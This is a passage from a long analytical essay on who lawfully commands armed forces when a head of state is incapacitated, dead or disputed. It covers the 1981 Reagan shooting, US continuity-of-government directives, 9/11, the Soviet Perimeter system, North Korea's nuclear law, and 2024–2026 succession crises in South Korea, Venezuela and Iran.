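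Reagan remained president with all his powers throughout, including the hours when he was unconscious. A machine that followed these rules and needed presidential approval would have sent its request to Reagan and waited for him to wake up. Waiting would have been correct under the rules but useless during a nuclear attack.

A rule that the vice president takes command whenever the president is unconscious would have contradicted the 25th Amendment. It would also have required reliable medical information, which was scarce even in the Situation Room. While drafting a public statement, officials argued over whether to describe Reagan as conscious, and one objected that the word would give the impression that he might not be. Shortly before five, officials in the room heard that he would be out of surgery in ten minutes, but he was still in surgery at about 5:20.

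A worse mistake concerned James Brady, the press secretary, whom Hinckley had shot in the head. Officials in the Situation Room heard that Brady was dead, and Allen called for a moment of silent prayer. A spokesman for the Senate Republican leader announced the death, and reporters believed that a White House press aide had confirmed it. Brady was alive and in surgery, but the officials took a while to find out, even though they had an open line to the hospital the whole time.

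Officials got through the afternoon by dividing up the work and putting off whatever needed a president. Haig's department sent reassuring messages to foreign governments, Weinberger increased readiness in ways he could reverse, and aides kept congressional leaders informed. One bill needed a signature, but not until the next day. Weinberger kept the airborne command post on the ground, ready to take off in eight minutes, and planned for Bush to go straight to it on landing if the situation got worse.

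The "football", the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike, was also near Bush, and Haig seemed satisfied with that. So Bush had access to the equipment for ordering a strike but not the legal authority. If missiles had been on their way that evening, officers would very likely have obeyed him anyway.

Bush was careful about appearances. When aides suggested that his helicopter land on the White House lawn, he replied that he felt strongly about the "proper mode of arrival" and would land at his official residence and drive from there, unless the situation required a faster route. He reached Andrews Air Force Base at 6:30 and the White House half an hour later, without having assumed the president's powers.

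## Secret continuity-of-government plans

If a secret arrangement lay behind Weinberger's claim to "the command authority" in March 1981, it probably belonged to the continuity-of-government plans, which were then about 25 years old. Planners wanted to move some of the president's successors out of Washington before a nuclear attack, and to give them staff, shelter and communications afterwards. They also had to deal with a legal problem, because the forces waiting for orders would need to know which survivor was now president, and a secret plan might name someone the published law did not.

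Government documents now give a fairly good picture of Jimmy Carter's programme. Public knowledge of Ronald Reagan's comes mostly from journalists and what participants told them, and the most troubling claims come from those accounts.

### Eisenhower's emergency managers

The earliest continuity directive appears to be a relocation plan that Dwight Eisenhower issued in 1955, according to *National Continuity Policy* (Petersen 2007), a briefing for Congress. According to Time's *The Doomsday Blueprints*, Eisenhower asked his Cabinet who would bury the dead and where anyone would find the tools, and he expected the surviving government to be running soup kitchens.

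The Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization's *Federal Emergency Plan D-Minus* covered the period during and after a "crippling attack", with separate plans for food, housing, power, transport and health. If the usual officials were dead, somebody else would have had to run programmes like these. In 1958 and 1959 Eisenhower secretly appointed "emergency designees" for such a disaster, signing the first letters on 6 March 1958. CONELRAD (2004), a website about Cold War culture, revealed the appointments.

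Six of the designees were private citizens. One was Frank Stanton, the president of CBS, who had no experience in government. Eisenhower asked him to oversee a federal communications agency after an attack, and Stanton agreed, though he was "startled by the breadth of the assignment", according to the History News Network. Fox News' *Eisenhower Had Plan for Continuity of Government* notes that the White House never announced the appointments. The idea was probably older than the letters, because the catalogue of the Eisenhower Library's *Emergency Action Series* lists files on emergency designees from March 1955.

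None of these people was to become president, so the letters did not change the line of succession. But they secretly gave private citizens powers that normally belong to Senate-confirmed officials. The letters also outlasted the administration. History News Network's *ATOMIC SECRETS* quotes a memorandum about them from Frederick Dutton, an aide to the new president, John F. Kennedy, to McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. An official who had not heard that a former president's letter was cancelled might obey it in good faith, because it would still look genuine.

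### Carter's dispersed successors

By the late 1970s the programme was in poor shape. William Odom, a military assistant in Carter's White House, complained that the agency in charge could not make every department review its draft emergency orders. In *A Review of Continuity for Government Programs*, he thought the plans for presidential successors too "close-hold and politically sensitive" for an ordinary committee of officials. He also mentioned plans for Congress that only two of its members knew about. His superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, ordered a wider study to recommend better procedures for presidential succession in a crisis (*Program Review*). False alarms of nuclear attack in November 1979 and June 1980 added to the worry, according to the Office of the Historian.

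Planners first had to decide where to put a successor. The addresses of the main relocation sites were public, so planners assumed that Soviet missiles would destroy them. The Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared in the National Security Council* compares the alternatives. A submarine would be hard to find, but a president might not reach it in time, and connecting it to the warning networks could give away its position. A ship's radio traffic would also give away its position. The planners tentatively preferred small teams that moved at random among places such as motels, schools and armouries, carrying portable communications equipment. A successor hidden this well is also hard for the armed forces to reach and identify.

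In an exercise called NINE LIVES on 6–8 May 1980, officials used stand-ins to test contingency plans for dispersing and supporting presidential successors. Under this interim arrangement, called Operation TREETOP, the president could send five potential successors out of Washington in a crisis, each with a small support team. In *Emergency Procedures for Presidential Succession*, Brzezinski (1980) told Carter that the arrangement greatly reduced the danger of a "surgical strike" on the national leadership.

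John Macy, who ran the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), was pleased with the exercise but sent Carter a list of problems. The teams needed more communications equipment, the helicopter arrangements needed another look, and nobody had a good procedure for choosing which successors to send or when. The programme was meant to produce a lawful president, but the legal details of succession were still unclear, and Macy had referred them to the Department of Justice. At Carter's request, Macy briefed at least the top five people in the line of succession.

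On 30 June 1980 Carter signed *Presidential Directive/NSC–58* (Office of the Historian, 1980). He wanted the presidency to survive repeated nuclear attacks over a long period and still be able to direct the forces, negotiate with the enemy and govern at home. He told FEMA to develop procedures with the Pentagon for "locating, communicating with, identifying, and authenticating dispersed successors", to provide "a basis for determining legal succession to the Presidency".

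The clause sets out something close to a procedure. Officials find a successor, open a link, establish who is on the other end and verify it. The results then inform a legal decision about who is president. The succession statute contains nothing this practical. The procedure would have helped with a missing Speaker, because officials could at least have established that they had tried to reach her and failed.

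But the directive does not specify who makes the legal decision. Suppose FEMA had good links to the secretaries of commerce and labor but heard nothing from the secretary of state. It would know who was available to lead, but not whether the secretary of state was dead or her radio had failed. Someone would have to decide how long to wait before passing over her.

Carter wanted the system to support at least five successors by 1984 and at least ten by the late 1980s. Defense Secretary Harold Brown set up a Joint Program Office to build it. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Continuity of Government/C3I* (1980), specifies support for five successors "simultaneously". The Pentagon declassified the memorandum in full only in September 2024. Supporting several successors at once makes it more likely that at least one survives. It also gives several people in different places the staff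 and equipment to act as president, perhaps without knowing who else is alive.

### Reagan's National Program Office

On 14 September 1982 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 55, "Enduring National Leadership". Its title and date appear in a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that collects government documents. The Reagan Library's *National Security Decision Directives (NSDDs)* skips number 55. Without the text, nobody outside the government can compare the directive with journalists' later reports about it.

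CNN broadcast the first detailed television account in November 1991, which AP summarised in *Secret Agency Devises Plan for Post-Attack Government* (1991). According to CNN, Reagan's directive authorised a National Program Office to ensure that civilians still led the country after a nuclear attack. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the White House staff, helped set it up. CNN reported that the office spent $8 billion on a support system for the president, including bunkers and communications built to withstand a nuclear attack. As recently as the previous winter, officials could not get the system to work. A House committee and the Army had been looking into irregular contracts since 1987.

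CNN also reported a plan for other people, some of whom had never won an election, to take over if all 17 of the president's legal successors were incapacitated. CNN named Howard Baker, a former Senate majority leader; Jeane Kirkpatrick, Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations; and Richard Helms, a former director of the CIA. The White House and the departments involved would not comment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Had Secret Succession List, Network Says*.

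The journalist James Mann described a different part of the programme in ABC News' *Secret 'Armageddon Plan' in Motion on 9/11* (2004). He said there were three teams of about 50 federal officials, each with a chief of staff and a Cabinet member "who was going to be the next president". If nuclear war seemed near, the teams would leave Washington for different parts of the country. One would take over the government, and if an attack destroyed that team, the next would take over.

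Mann (2004) wrote in *The Armageddon Plan* that Dick Cheney, then a congressman, and Donald Rumsfeld, then running a drug company, disappeared for three or four days at least once a year during the 1980s to practise with the teams. Rumsfeld had been secretary of defense and knew how an administration worked, but he held no government job that would have given him a legal role in running one.

On 18 June 1986, Attorney General Edwin Meese arrived at Andrews Air Force Base before dawn, along with dozens of people from the Pentagon, the State Department, the White House and the intelligence agencies. The Week's *Washington's secret Doomsday plans* describes the gathering as part of Reagan's effort to prepare the country to rebuild after a nuclear war. Meese was in the statutory line of succession, so his presence doesn't show whether the plan followed the law.

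Mann's teams and CNN's list may have been two stages of one plan. A Cabinet secretary is normally in the statutory line already, while the reported list was for a disaster that had exhausted the line. Planners seem to have chosen in advance which Cabinet members would have a staff and working radios, and to have considered what to do if every lawful successor was gone. The Atlantic, which published Mann's article, went further than this evidence supports when it described a programme "designed to set aside the legal lines of succession", as quoted by the French-language site Dedefensa.

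The secret plans could have changed who governed by affecting which successor could communicate with the forces. If the secretary of state survived in a country house with no secure telephone, while the secretary of commerce sat in a bunker with 50 officials and a line to the bombers, the forces would hear only from the secretary of commerce, even though the secretary of state had the better legal claim.

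### Whether such a successor could be lawful

Mann said that neither federal law nor the Constitution ever authorised Reagan's arrangement. How far he was right depends on who would have taken over. If the leader of the surviving team was a confirmed, eligible Cabinet secretary and everyone above him in the line of succession was dead or disabled, the 1947 act made him acting president, and the secret directive added nothing to his claim. If someone above him was alive and able to serve, the act gave the powers to that person, and Reagan's directive could not change this because a president cannot amend a statute by directive.

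Helms would have had a much harder case to make, because he had left government years earlier and only Congress can add an office to the line of succession. A president could have nominated him to the Cabinet or, if the office was vacant, to the vice presidency, but he would have needed confirmation in Congress either way.

Delegation does not solve this problem. Eisenhower's advance instructions on nuclear weapons did not give generals the president's other powers, such as signing bills, appointing a Cabinet and ending the war. A delegate would also answer to no one if the president and every lawful successor had died.

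The last argument is necessity. If all 17 successors were dead, the law would not provide a president, so a secret list would displace nobody, and a country under nuclear attack might prefer Howard Baker to a contest among generals. Congress, if enough members survived, could approve the arrangement later. This seems a reasonable justification for a desperate act, but an officer who followed Baker's orders would be relying on necessity instead of law. The argument also fails if even one successor is alive, such as a secretary of education out of contact in Denver.

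Defenders of the programme can reply that a continuity plan only helps lawful successors survive and communicate. This defence is persuasive for the programmes whose documents are public. Carter wrote of "legal succession", and Macy's staff briefed everyone in the line of succession below the vice president. Bill Clinton's Presidential Decision Directive 67 of 1998, which the White House has partly released, provides for succession and the emergency delegation of authority "in accordance with applicable law". For Reagan's programme, the defence remains a guess about a directive that outsiders have not seen, and it does not easily explain why the planners wanted Helms.

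### 11 September 2001

The end of the Cold War put the project in doubt. *‘Continuity of Government’ Planning* cites a 1994 New York Times report that the project had "less than six months to live". Some of the nuclear preparations may well have ended, but Clinton's 1998 directive continued the policy and extended it to terrorism.

Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, told ABC News that officials activated "the entire continuity-of-government program" on the morning of 11 September 2001. Every federal agency received an order to open and staff an alternative headquarters outside Washington as soon as possible. ABC News thought this was probably the first time anyone had used the plan for real. In the transcript of the broadcast, *The Armageddon Plan*, Mann says Cheney, by then vice president, went to the bunker and told George W. Bush to stay out of town.

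Some of these measures lasted for months. In March 2002 Bush confirmed that officials were living and working in bunkers outside the capital in case terrorists attacked it with a nuclear weapon. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Shadow government in hiding in case of attack* put their number at 75 or more. Bush kept all his powers throughout, so the phrase "shadow government" is misleading if it suggests a second president. The officials were in the bunkers in case the ordinary government could no longer work.

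The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, examined the dispute about command over the hijacked airliners that morning in its 2004 report. Between about 10:10 and 10:15, a military aide told Cheney, in the shelter under the White House, that an aircraft was approaching Washington and asked whether fighters could engage it. Cheney said yes. He told the commission that Bush had given him that authority by telephone shortly before, and Bush gave the same account. The commission found no record of such a call, although the morning's logs were incomplete. It did find a record of a call at 10:18, which Cheney made after Joshua Bolten, a White House aide, suggested that he confirm the order with the president.

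If Bush had already approved, Cheney was passing on a president's order. Otherwise, Cheney gave the order without authority, because nobody had transferred the president's powers to him. Bush's approval a few minutes later could cover what the fighters did afterwards, but it would have come too late for an airliner shot down at 10:16. The aircraft the aide was describing, United Airlines Flight 93, had already crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03.

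Officers at the air-defence headquarters for the north-east learned of the order at 10:31 but did not pass it to the pilots over Washington because they were unsure how the pilots should carry it out. A few minutes later, other fighters took off from Andrews after the Secret Service asked for help, and their pilots had permission to shoot. Bush and Cheney told the commission that they had not known about the Andrews fighters. Fighters over Washington were therefore flying under two different sets of instructions, even though nobody disputed who was president.

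### The directives since 2007

On 9 May 2007 Bush replaced Clinton's directive with the *National Continuity Policy*, usually called NSPD-51. Most of it concerns ordinary administration. Agencies must plan for emergencies that come without warning, be fully working at another site within 12 hours, and keep their most important functions going for up to 30 days. They must also write their own orders of succession in advance. The president sets a readiness level, which determines how far agencies must prepare.

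Under paragraphs 20 and 21, which matter most to a military force, officials must carry out the directive consistently with the Constitution's succession provisions and the 1947 act, and the directive may not affect the military chain of command. Based on this public text, a continuity plan can change where a successor works and how the successor sends orders, but not who has the authority to give them.

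NSPD-51 also has classified annexes, some at the highest level of secrecy. Bush made them part of the directive, so paragraph 20 applies to them too, and an annex that put a private citizen ahead of a living cabinet secretary would violate it. It is less clear what "consistent with" would rule out if no one in the statutory line were left. Readers without the right clearance also can't check whether the annexes comply.

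Presidents have often replaced or revised this policy. The table lists the main directives on presidential continuity since Carter. The earlier ones come from Petersen's history.

| Date | President | Directive |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 1980 | Carter | Presidential Directive 58 |
| 14 September 1982 | Reagan | National Security Decision Directive 55 |
| 18 April 1990 | George H. W. Bush | National Security Directive 37 |
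| 2 June 1992 | George H. W. Bush | National Security Directive 69 |
| 21 October 1998 | Clinton | Presidential Decision Directive 67 |
| 9 May 2007 | George W. Bush | NSPD-51 |
| July 2016 | Obama | Presidential Policy Directive 40 |
| 19 January 2025 | Biden | National Security Memorandum 32 |

Joe Biden signed the last of these on his final full day in office. The same day, the White House's *Executive Order on the Partial Revocation of Executive Order 13961* (2025) cancelled much of Donald Trump's December 2020 order on keeping federal agencies working. Biden also replaced the committee that Trump had put in charge with a "Restricted Principals Committee", which the new memorandum describes.

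Two months later Trump, back in office, ordered a review of both of Biden's documents, according to the White House's published text of the order. Ballotpedia's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) records that his national security adviser had 180 days to examine all continuity policies and recommend changes. That deadline passed in September 2025. It is unclear what Trump decided or whether Biden's memorandum is still in force, and any replacement may be classified.

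### Draft orders and the designated survivor

The White House also keeps presidential emergency action documents, which are draft orders ready for a president to sign in an emergency. Vice's *Emergency Action Documents Show How the White House Plans for Apocalypse* quotes an official definition of them as "pre-coordinated legal documents". They can be proclamations, executive orders or messages to Congress. Carter's aides found the drafts they inherited "badly out of date", according to the National Security Archive's *The Presidential “Football”*. A draft takes effect only when a president signs it, so it saves time once the succession is settled but doesn't help settle it. Two people who each claim to be acting president could both sign copies of the same document.

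The briefcase known as the football raises the same difficulty. *Presidents and the 'Nuclear Football'* (Burr, 2025) says it holds what a president "or his successor" would need to order military action. Vice presidents have had one nearby since the late 1970s. On 6 January 2021, a Coast Guard officer carried one down a staircase behind Mike Pence as they escaped the crowd in the Capitol. Like George H. W. Bush in 1981, Pence had the equipment but not the authority to use it.

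The most visible part of continuity planning is the designated survivor, a Cabinet member who stays away when most of the line of succession gathers in one building, as for the president's annual address to Congress. This is a custom that no statute requires. Being chosen does not change the person's place in the line, so a Speaker who survived an attack and could serve would still come first. The White House has to choose someone eligible to be president.

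### Obeying a rule that few people may read

Suppose a drone command in the Pacific loses contact with Washington after an explosion there. An hour later, it receives a message with valid codes that names a former senator as acting president under a classified annex. If the message had named the secretary of the treasury, the officers could have consulted the 1947 act and asked what had happened to the four people ahead of her. They have no public text for checking the former senator's place in the succession, and valid codes can't substitute for one.

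A secret rule would not stay secret for long if officials gave it to every unit beforehand. Clinton restricted access to his directive to people with a strict need to know and a top-secret clearance. That restriction might work for a few headquarters, but it would not work for hundreds of thousands of drones, because an enemy who recovered one from the sea could try to read its memory. If only a few officials know the rule, the force has to rely on what they say the rule is, and the attack that makes the rule necessary may kill them.

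A more ordinary danger is that bases may hold different versions of a secret annex. An officer can look up the current text of a public statute, but only people on the distribution list learn of a change to a secret annex. A base that missed the January 2025 change might still follow an older annex, and a base with the new one might reject its orders. Each would have good reason to think it was following the current rule. The two might be unable to discuss the difference over an open line without revealing what the annexes contain.

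Secrecy would also help a forger, because a real plan, like a fake one, would be unfamiliar to nearly everyone who received it, give unusual power to an unexpected person and demand quick obedience. The Pentagon could give each unit a digital fingerprint of the current plan, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. A unit could then check a plan on arrival without having stored it beforehand. This would catch most forgeries and many outdated copies, but a matching fingerprint shows only that officials approved the text, which could still be unlawful.

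There are still serious reasons for secrecy. Carter's planners expected the Soviet Union to hit the relocation sites because their addresses were public. An enemy who knew each successor's destination, route and radio frequencies could plan to kill them all in the first hour. Publishing a longer list of successors could also endanger people who are now safe because nobody thinks of them as future presidents.

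Most of that argument concerns places, movements and equipment. The names at the top of the line of succession are already public, because anyone can read the 1947 act and look up who holds each office. These people are protected because an enemy does not know where they will be. For example, the law under which a designated survivor would take over is public, but only a few people know where that person is. Some openness also helps deterrence, because an enemy who does not know that lawful successors would survive has less reason to hold back.

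The argument for secrecy is strongest for the reported list of people outside the line of succession, since publishing it would create new targets. But Congress could create a few Senate-confirmed posts for people who live far from Washington and add those posts to the end of the line by statute. The officeholders would need some protection, and their movements could stay classified. An officer who received an order from one of them could then look up the name.

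## Leaders dead or disputed in other countries

American succession law designates another person to give orders when a leader is lost. The Soviet Union and North Korea instead decided in advance how their nuclear forces should respond if an enemy struck the leadership, so that a counterattack would not have to wait for a successor. Since late 2024, South Korea, Venezuela and Iran have each had to establish who held the powers of a lost or suspended leader, and each had a written constitution that seemed to cover the case.

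### The Soviet Perimeter system

Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, was a Soviet system for ordering a nuclear counterattack after an American strike had killed the leadership. Engineers first tested it in 1984. The public evidence comes mostly from people who served the Soviet state. According to *The dead hand* (2009), the researcher Bruce Blair revealed the first details in 1993. Wired later published a fuller description, based on an interview with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces and General Staff. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, he said the system entered service in 1985.

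In Wired's account, Perimeter lay mostly dormant until a senior official switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected them, it tested its communication links to the General Staff. If the links worked and no further signs of attack came for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, the system shut down, on the assumption that somebody was still alive to order a counterattack. If the links were dead, authority to launch bypassed every normal level of command and went to the officers on duty in a protected bunker. They could launch special rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

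This rule transfers a single power to officers selected by where they are when the links fail, and it doesn't identify a new head of state. Nobody would have had to search a list or wait for a missing official, but the officers would have had no authority to do anything else, such as negotiate an end to the war.

It is uncertain whether the officers had a choice. *The dead hand* describes declassified interviews with former Soviet officials that raise the possibility of a fully automatic system, with no human approval after the trigger. Some of the officials doubted its reliability, and some questioned whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Yarynich's account, with people in the bunker, is more detailed, and he had served in the relevant forces, but he may not have known every version that engineers considered.

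Yarynich also defended the idea. A leader who sees a doubtful radar warning has minutes to decide whether to launch before enemy missiles arrive. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait, because retaliation would follow even if the warning was real and he died. This is a serious argument, because Perimeter would reduce the pressure to act on poor evidence. But it holds only if the later, automatic part of the decision is more reliable than the leader's judgement in those minutes.

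### North Korea's 2022 law

North Korea's assembly unanimously passed a new law on nuclear forces on 8 September 2022, according to IFANS's *DPRK’s Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*. The law gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons. Under the law, if an attack by hostile forces puts the command and control system "in danger", "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", in a translation from the North Korean state news agency quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*. The strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance", as the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* quotes the text.

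"Automatically" could mean either that a machine launches the missiles or that officers carry out a standing order without asking anyone. The clause does not name anyone to take over Kim's authority. APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* notes that the law sets up an organisation to assist Kim with nuclear decisions, but says the organisation's role will probably be nominal. In September 2023 the assembly also wrote the policy of developing nuclear weapons into the constitution, but did not define the trigger any further.

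| | Perimeter, in Wired's account | North Korea's 2022 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A senior official switches the system on | The leadership decides on an operation plan |
| Trigger | Signs of nuclear explosions, and dead links to the General Staff | An attack that endangers command and control |
| Who acts | Duty officers in a bunker | Not stated in the clause |
| What stops it | Working links and a quiet interval, or officers who refuse | Not stated in the clause |

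Perimeter's trigger is much narrower than North Korea's, because it requires that nuclear explosions have already happened and that the leadership is already silent. North Korea's condition can be met while Kim is alive, in contact and able to decide, because it requires only danger to the command system, not its loss. The clause also doesn't require the attack to be nuclear. A conventional missile strike on a communications bunker would seem to be enough, and perhaps a cyberattack would be too.

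Perimeter would order a counterattack by mistake only if several things went wrong together, but one event could cause more than one of them. An accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow might register on the sensors and cut the links to the General Staff at the same moment. Robert McNamara had a similar worry about American commanders in 1963. The on-off switch protects the country in quiet years, but not in a crisis, when the system is on. The officers in the bunker would then be the last check, and they would know little more than what the instruments showed.

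A single error might falsely trigger a North Korean nuclear strike when no war has begun. The Arms Control Association notes that South Korean and American forces have rehearsed strikes on the North's leadership, and a failed communications link during such an exercise could resemble the start of a real strike. APLN warns of nuclear use "by accident, miscalculation, miscommunication", and analysts cited in Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive* saw a greater chance of catastrophic error if Kim delegates launch authority to lower commanders.

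The vagueness is probably deliberate. Pyongyang wants enemies to believe that killing Kim would not save them, and a vague condition leaves them unsure how much they could safely attack. But it also leaves a North Korean officer, or any software that assists him, without a test for whether the condition has been met. The assembly at least published the rule, whereas the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which limited its value as a deterrent.

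### South Korea: how many votes remove an acting president

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, whose members defied them and voted the decree down. According to the Associated Press' *South Korean Prime Minister Han Duck-soo reinstated as acting president* (2025), senior officers have said Yoon ordered them to drag lawmakers out before they could vote, while Yoon says the troops were there to keep order. Yoon still had the power to command the troops, whether or not such an order was lawful.

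Yoon kept that power for another 11 days. On 8 December the leader of his own party announced that he would take no further part in state affairs and that the party and the prime minister would manage the country. A defence ministry spokesman pointed out the next day that the president still had legal control of the forces. A party leader has no authority to suspend a commander-in-chief, just as Edwin Meese had no authority to allocate command by telephone in 1981.

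The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December. In South Korea, impeachment immediately suspends a president's powers, whereas an American president keeps them unless the Senate convicts. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo became acting president and took command of the armed forces. Within two weeks he had quarrelled with the opposition over filling three empty seats on the Constitutional Court, which would decide Yoon's case. The opposition then moved to impeach Han too.

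The South Korean constitution requires two-thirds of the Assembly's 300 members, or 200 votes, to impeach a president, and a majority, or 151 votes, to impeach a prime minister. It sets no separate threshold for a prime minister who is acting as president. On 27 December Speaker Woo Won-shik ruled that the lower threshold applied, and 192 members voted to impeach Han while the ruling party boycotted, according to *Impeachment of Han Duck-soo*, an encyclopedia article. Finance Minister Choi Sang-mok became acting president.

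The count fell between the two thresholds, so command of the forces depended on which one applied. Choi was in command if Woo was right, while Han had never lost his powers if the ruling party was right. Both sides had a reasonable argument. Han was only the prime minister and had not been elected president. But the higher threshold exists to protect the person exercising a president's powers from a bare majority, and Han was exercising them. He disagreed with the vote but stepped aside, saying he wanted to avoid adding to the confusion.

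The Constitutional Court ruled on 24 March 2025, 87 days after the impeachment (Kwak, *How did Prime Minister Han Duck-soo get reinstated?*, 2025). Five of the eight justices found no sufficient ground to remove Han, and one would have removed him. The other two thought the case should never have reached the court, because lawmakers had lacked the larger majority (Taipei Times, 2025). The court rejected Han's objection about the number of votes (Asia Business Daily, *Constitutional Court Dismisses Han Deok-su Impeachment... 5 Dismissed, 2 Rejected, 1 Accepted*, 2025), so the vote to suspend him had been valid even though the charges failed. Han returned to power as soon as the court ruled.

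Command had changed hands three times in just over three months. On 4 April the court removed Yoon, and on 10 April it voted six to two to dismiss a separate petition by ruling-party lawmakers against Woo, according to Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Dismisses Ruling on Quorum for Impeachment of Acting President*.

If the two dissenting justices had persuaded three more, Choi would have spent 87 days giving orders to the armed forces without sound legal authority. The court might well have protected his past official acts, since undoing them all would have caused chaos, but it could not have undone a missile strike. Cho Han-chang, one of the two justices who thought the vote invalid, was himself appointed by Choi, who had filled two of the court's empty seats on 31 December. If the vote was invalid, Choi arguably had no power to appoint him.

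### Venezuela: an absence of neither kind

American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and flew him to New York to face drug charges. The Venezuelan constitution distinguishes between temporary and absolute absences of a president. During a temporary absence, the vice president takes over for 90 days, which the National Assembly can extend by 90 more. If an absolute absence occurs in the first four years of a term, as Maduro's did, the vice president takes over only until an election, which must be held within 30 days.

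The constitutional chamber of the supreme court, the Tribunal Supremo de Justicia (2026), acted the same day on its own initiative. It found a "forced absence", a term the constitution does not use, and ordered Vice President Delcy Rodríguez to exercise all the powers of the presidency. The judges explicitly left it to other bodies to decide whether the absence was temporary or absolute. They also ordered immediate notice to Rodríguez, the National Defence Council, the military high command and the National Assembly.

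The ruling was about as good as a ruling can be for an officer who needed to know whose orders to obey that night. It named one person, came within hours and went directly to the high command. Rodríguez would also have taken command under either constitutional category, so the new category did not change who commanded the forces in January. The ruling left out when her powers would end.

If Maduro's absence was absolute, Venezuela had to hold an election within 30 days. If it was temporary, a 90-day limit had begun. Hernández (2026) argues in *Constitutional Authoritarian Populism in Venezuela after Maduro* that the chamber invented a third category to let Rodríguez govern indefinitely, free of the limits on the other two. He sees a precedent in January 2013, when the same chamber let Maduro govern for the sick Hugo Chávez without declaring a vacancy.

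The judges argued that the constitution did not literally provide for a foreign force seizing the president, which is true but hardly justifies a third category of absence. Caracas Chronicles' *What the Venezuelan Constitution Says When the President is Absent* (2026) reads the constitution as placing every absence in one of the two existing categories. Since the chamber described Maduro's incapacity as temporary and relied on the article about temporary absence, it could have started the 90-day clock and left the harder question for April. The classification is still open ten months later, which is harder to defend than an emergency delay of a few days.

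The Los Angeles Times' *Venezuela’s Delcy Rodríguez remains acting president after her initial 90-day appointment expired* (2026) reported that Rodríguez stayed in office after the first 90 days ended on 3 April without any public vote to extend them. The 90-day limit comes from the constitution, although the newspaper attributed it to the court's order, which contains no limit. An extended mandate would have run out on 3 July, and MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026) reported that it was unclear what would follow.

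Even after the full 180 days, it may not be clear whether the absence is permanent. According to Caracas Chronicles, it must then count as permanent. Hernández says it becomes permanent only if the Assembly declares it so, although he thinks the Assembly would be obliged to do this. On his reading, a program that counted the days correctly could still have to wait for a vote that Rodríguez's party, which controls the Assembly, does not want to hold.

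In November the Assembly had still not classified the absence, and Rodríguez had not named a vice president, according to Caraota Digital's *¿Quién se queda a cargo en ausencia de Delcy Rodríguez?*. She had just left for a climate summit in Turkey, and there was no vice president to cover for her, as one is supposed to when the president travels. If she had died on the trip, the armed forces would have faced the same question as in January, but without a vice president for the court to name.

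The armed forces seem to have accepted her early. On 29 January they presented her with a baton of command and a replica of Simón Bolívar's sword, according to INE's *RESUMEN NOTAS ENERO 2026* (2026), a government compilation of official news. In March the United States recognised her as Venezuela's "sole Head of State", although Maduro was still president under the court's order. The two governments disagreed about her title but agreed that she was exercising the president's powers.

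### Iran: orders from a council, and instructions given earlier

Iran's supreme leader ranks above the president and commands the armed forces. American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026. Under Article 111 of the constitution, a council of the president, the head of the judiciary and a jurist from the Guardian Council takes over until an elected assembly of 88 clerics chooses a new leader. The clerics must act "in the shortest possible time", but they have no formal deadline, according to Straight Arrow News' *Who rules Iran next?*

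Stephen N R reports in *Who is running Iran now?* that the council was at work by 1 March. Its members were President Masoud Pezeshkian, the judiciary chief Gholamhossein Mohseni-Ejei and the cleric Alireza Arafi. The law had put a council in place within a day, under bombardment. Under Articles 110 and 111, which the Office of the Supreme Leader publishes, the council takes over supreme command, but it needs the approval of three-quarters of another body, the Expediency Council, to declare war or peace or to appoint the top commanders. Israel said that its strikes had killed 40 commanders, including the chief of staff, and the three men could not fill the most senior posts on their own. Article 111 also seems to have no rule for resolving disagreements among them.

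On the day the council began work, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told Al Jazeera that a strike on Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States, "was not our choice". He said military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on "general instructions" given to them in advance (quoted in full in Arab Times, *Iran’s military units are acting independently*, 2026). The armed forces' General Staff denied any strike on Oman, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran rejects any military attack on Oman amid Gulf conflict* (2026). Araghchi had a diplomatic reason to disown the attack, and the General Staff had an equally good reason not to admit that it had lost control.

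Under an established policy, which Araghchi called "mosaic defence", local commanders can act without orders from Tehran if an enemy disrupts or destroys the central leadership. The public accounts do not mention any limit like the one in Dwight Eisenhower's nuclear instructions, which lapsed once a commander could reach the president or a stand-in.

On 6 March, the council tried to regain control by ordering the forces to stop attacking neighbouring countries unless someone attacked Iran from their territory. Pezeshkian announced the order the next day. Tag (2026) reported in *Iranian President Apologizes to Neighbors and Rejects U.S. Surrender Demand* that he apologised to the neighbours and said the forces had been working under a kind of "fire at will" authority. Harisi (2026) reported in *Iran’s President says forces ordered to stop Gulf attacks* that dozens of attacks on Gulf countries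 followed the decision, including three attempts to hit a Saudi oilfield.

This may have been disobedience, or isolated units may not have received the order or may have thought the exception applied. Tehran had claimed throughout that it was aiming at American forces in the Gulf states. Each commander apparently had to judge whether an attack had come from a given country, which was hard to find out without contact with headquarters. A few hours after Pezeshkian's speech, the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit an American air combat centre near Abu Dhabi, a strike they could have presented as obeying the council.

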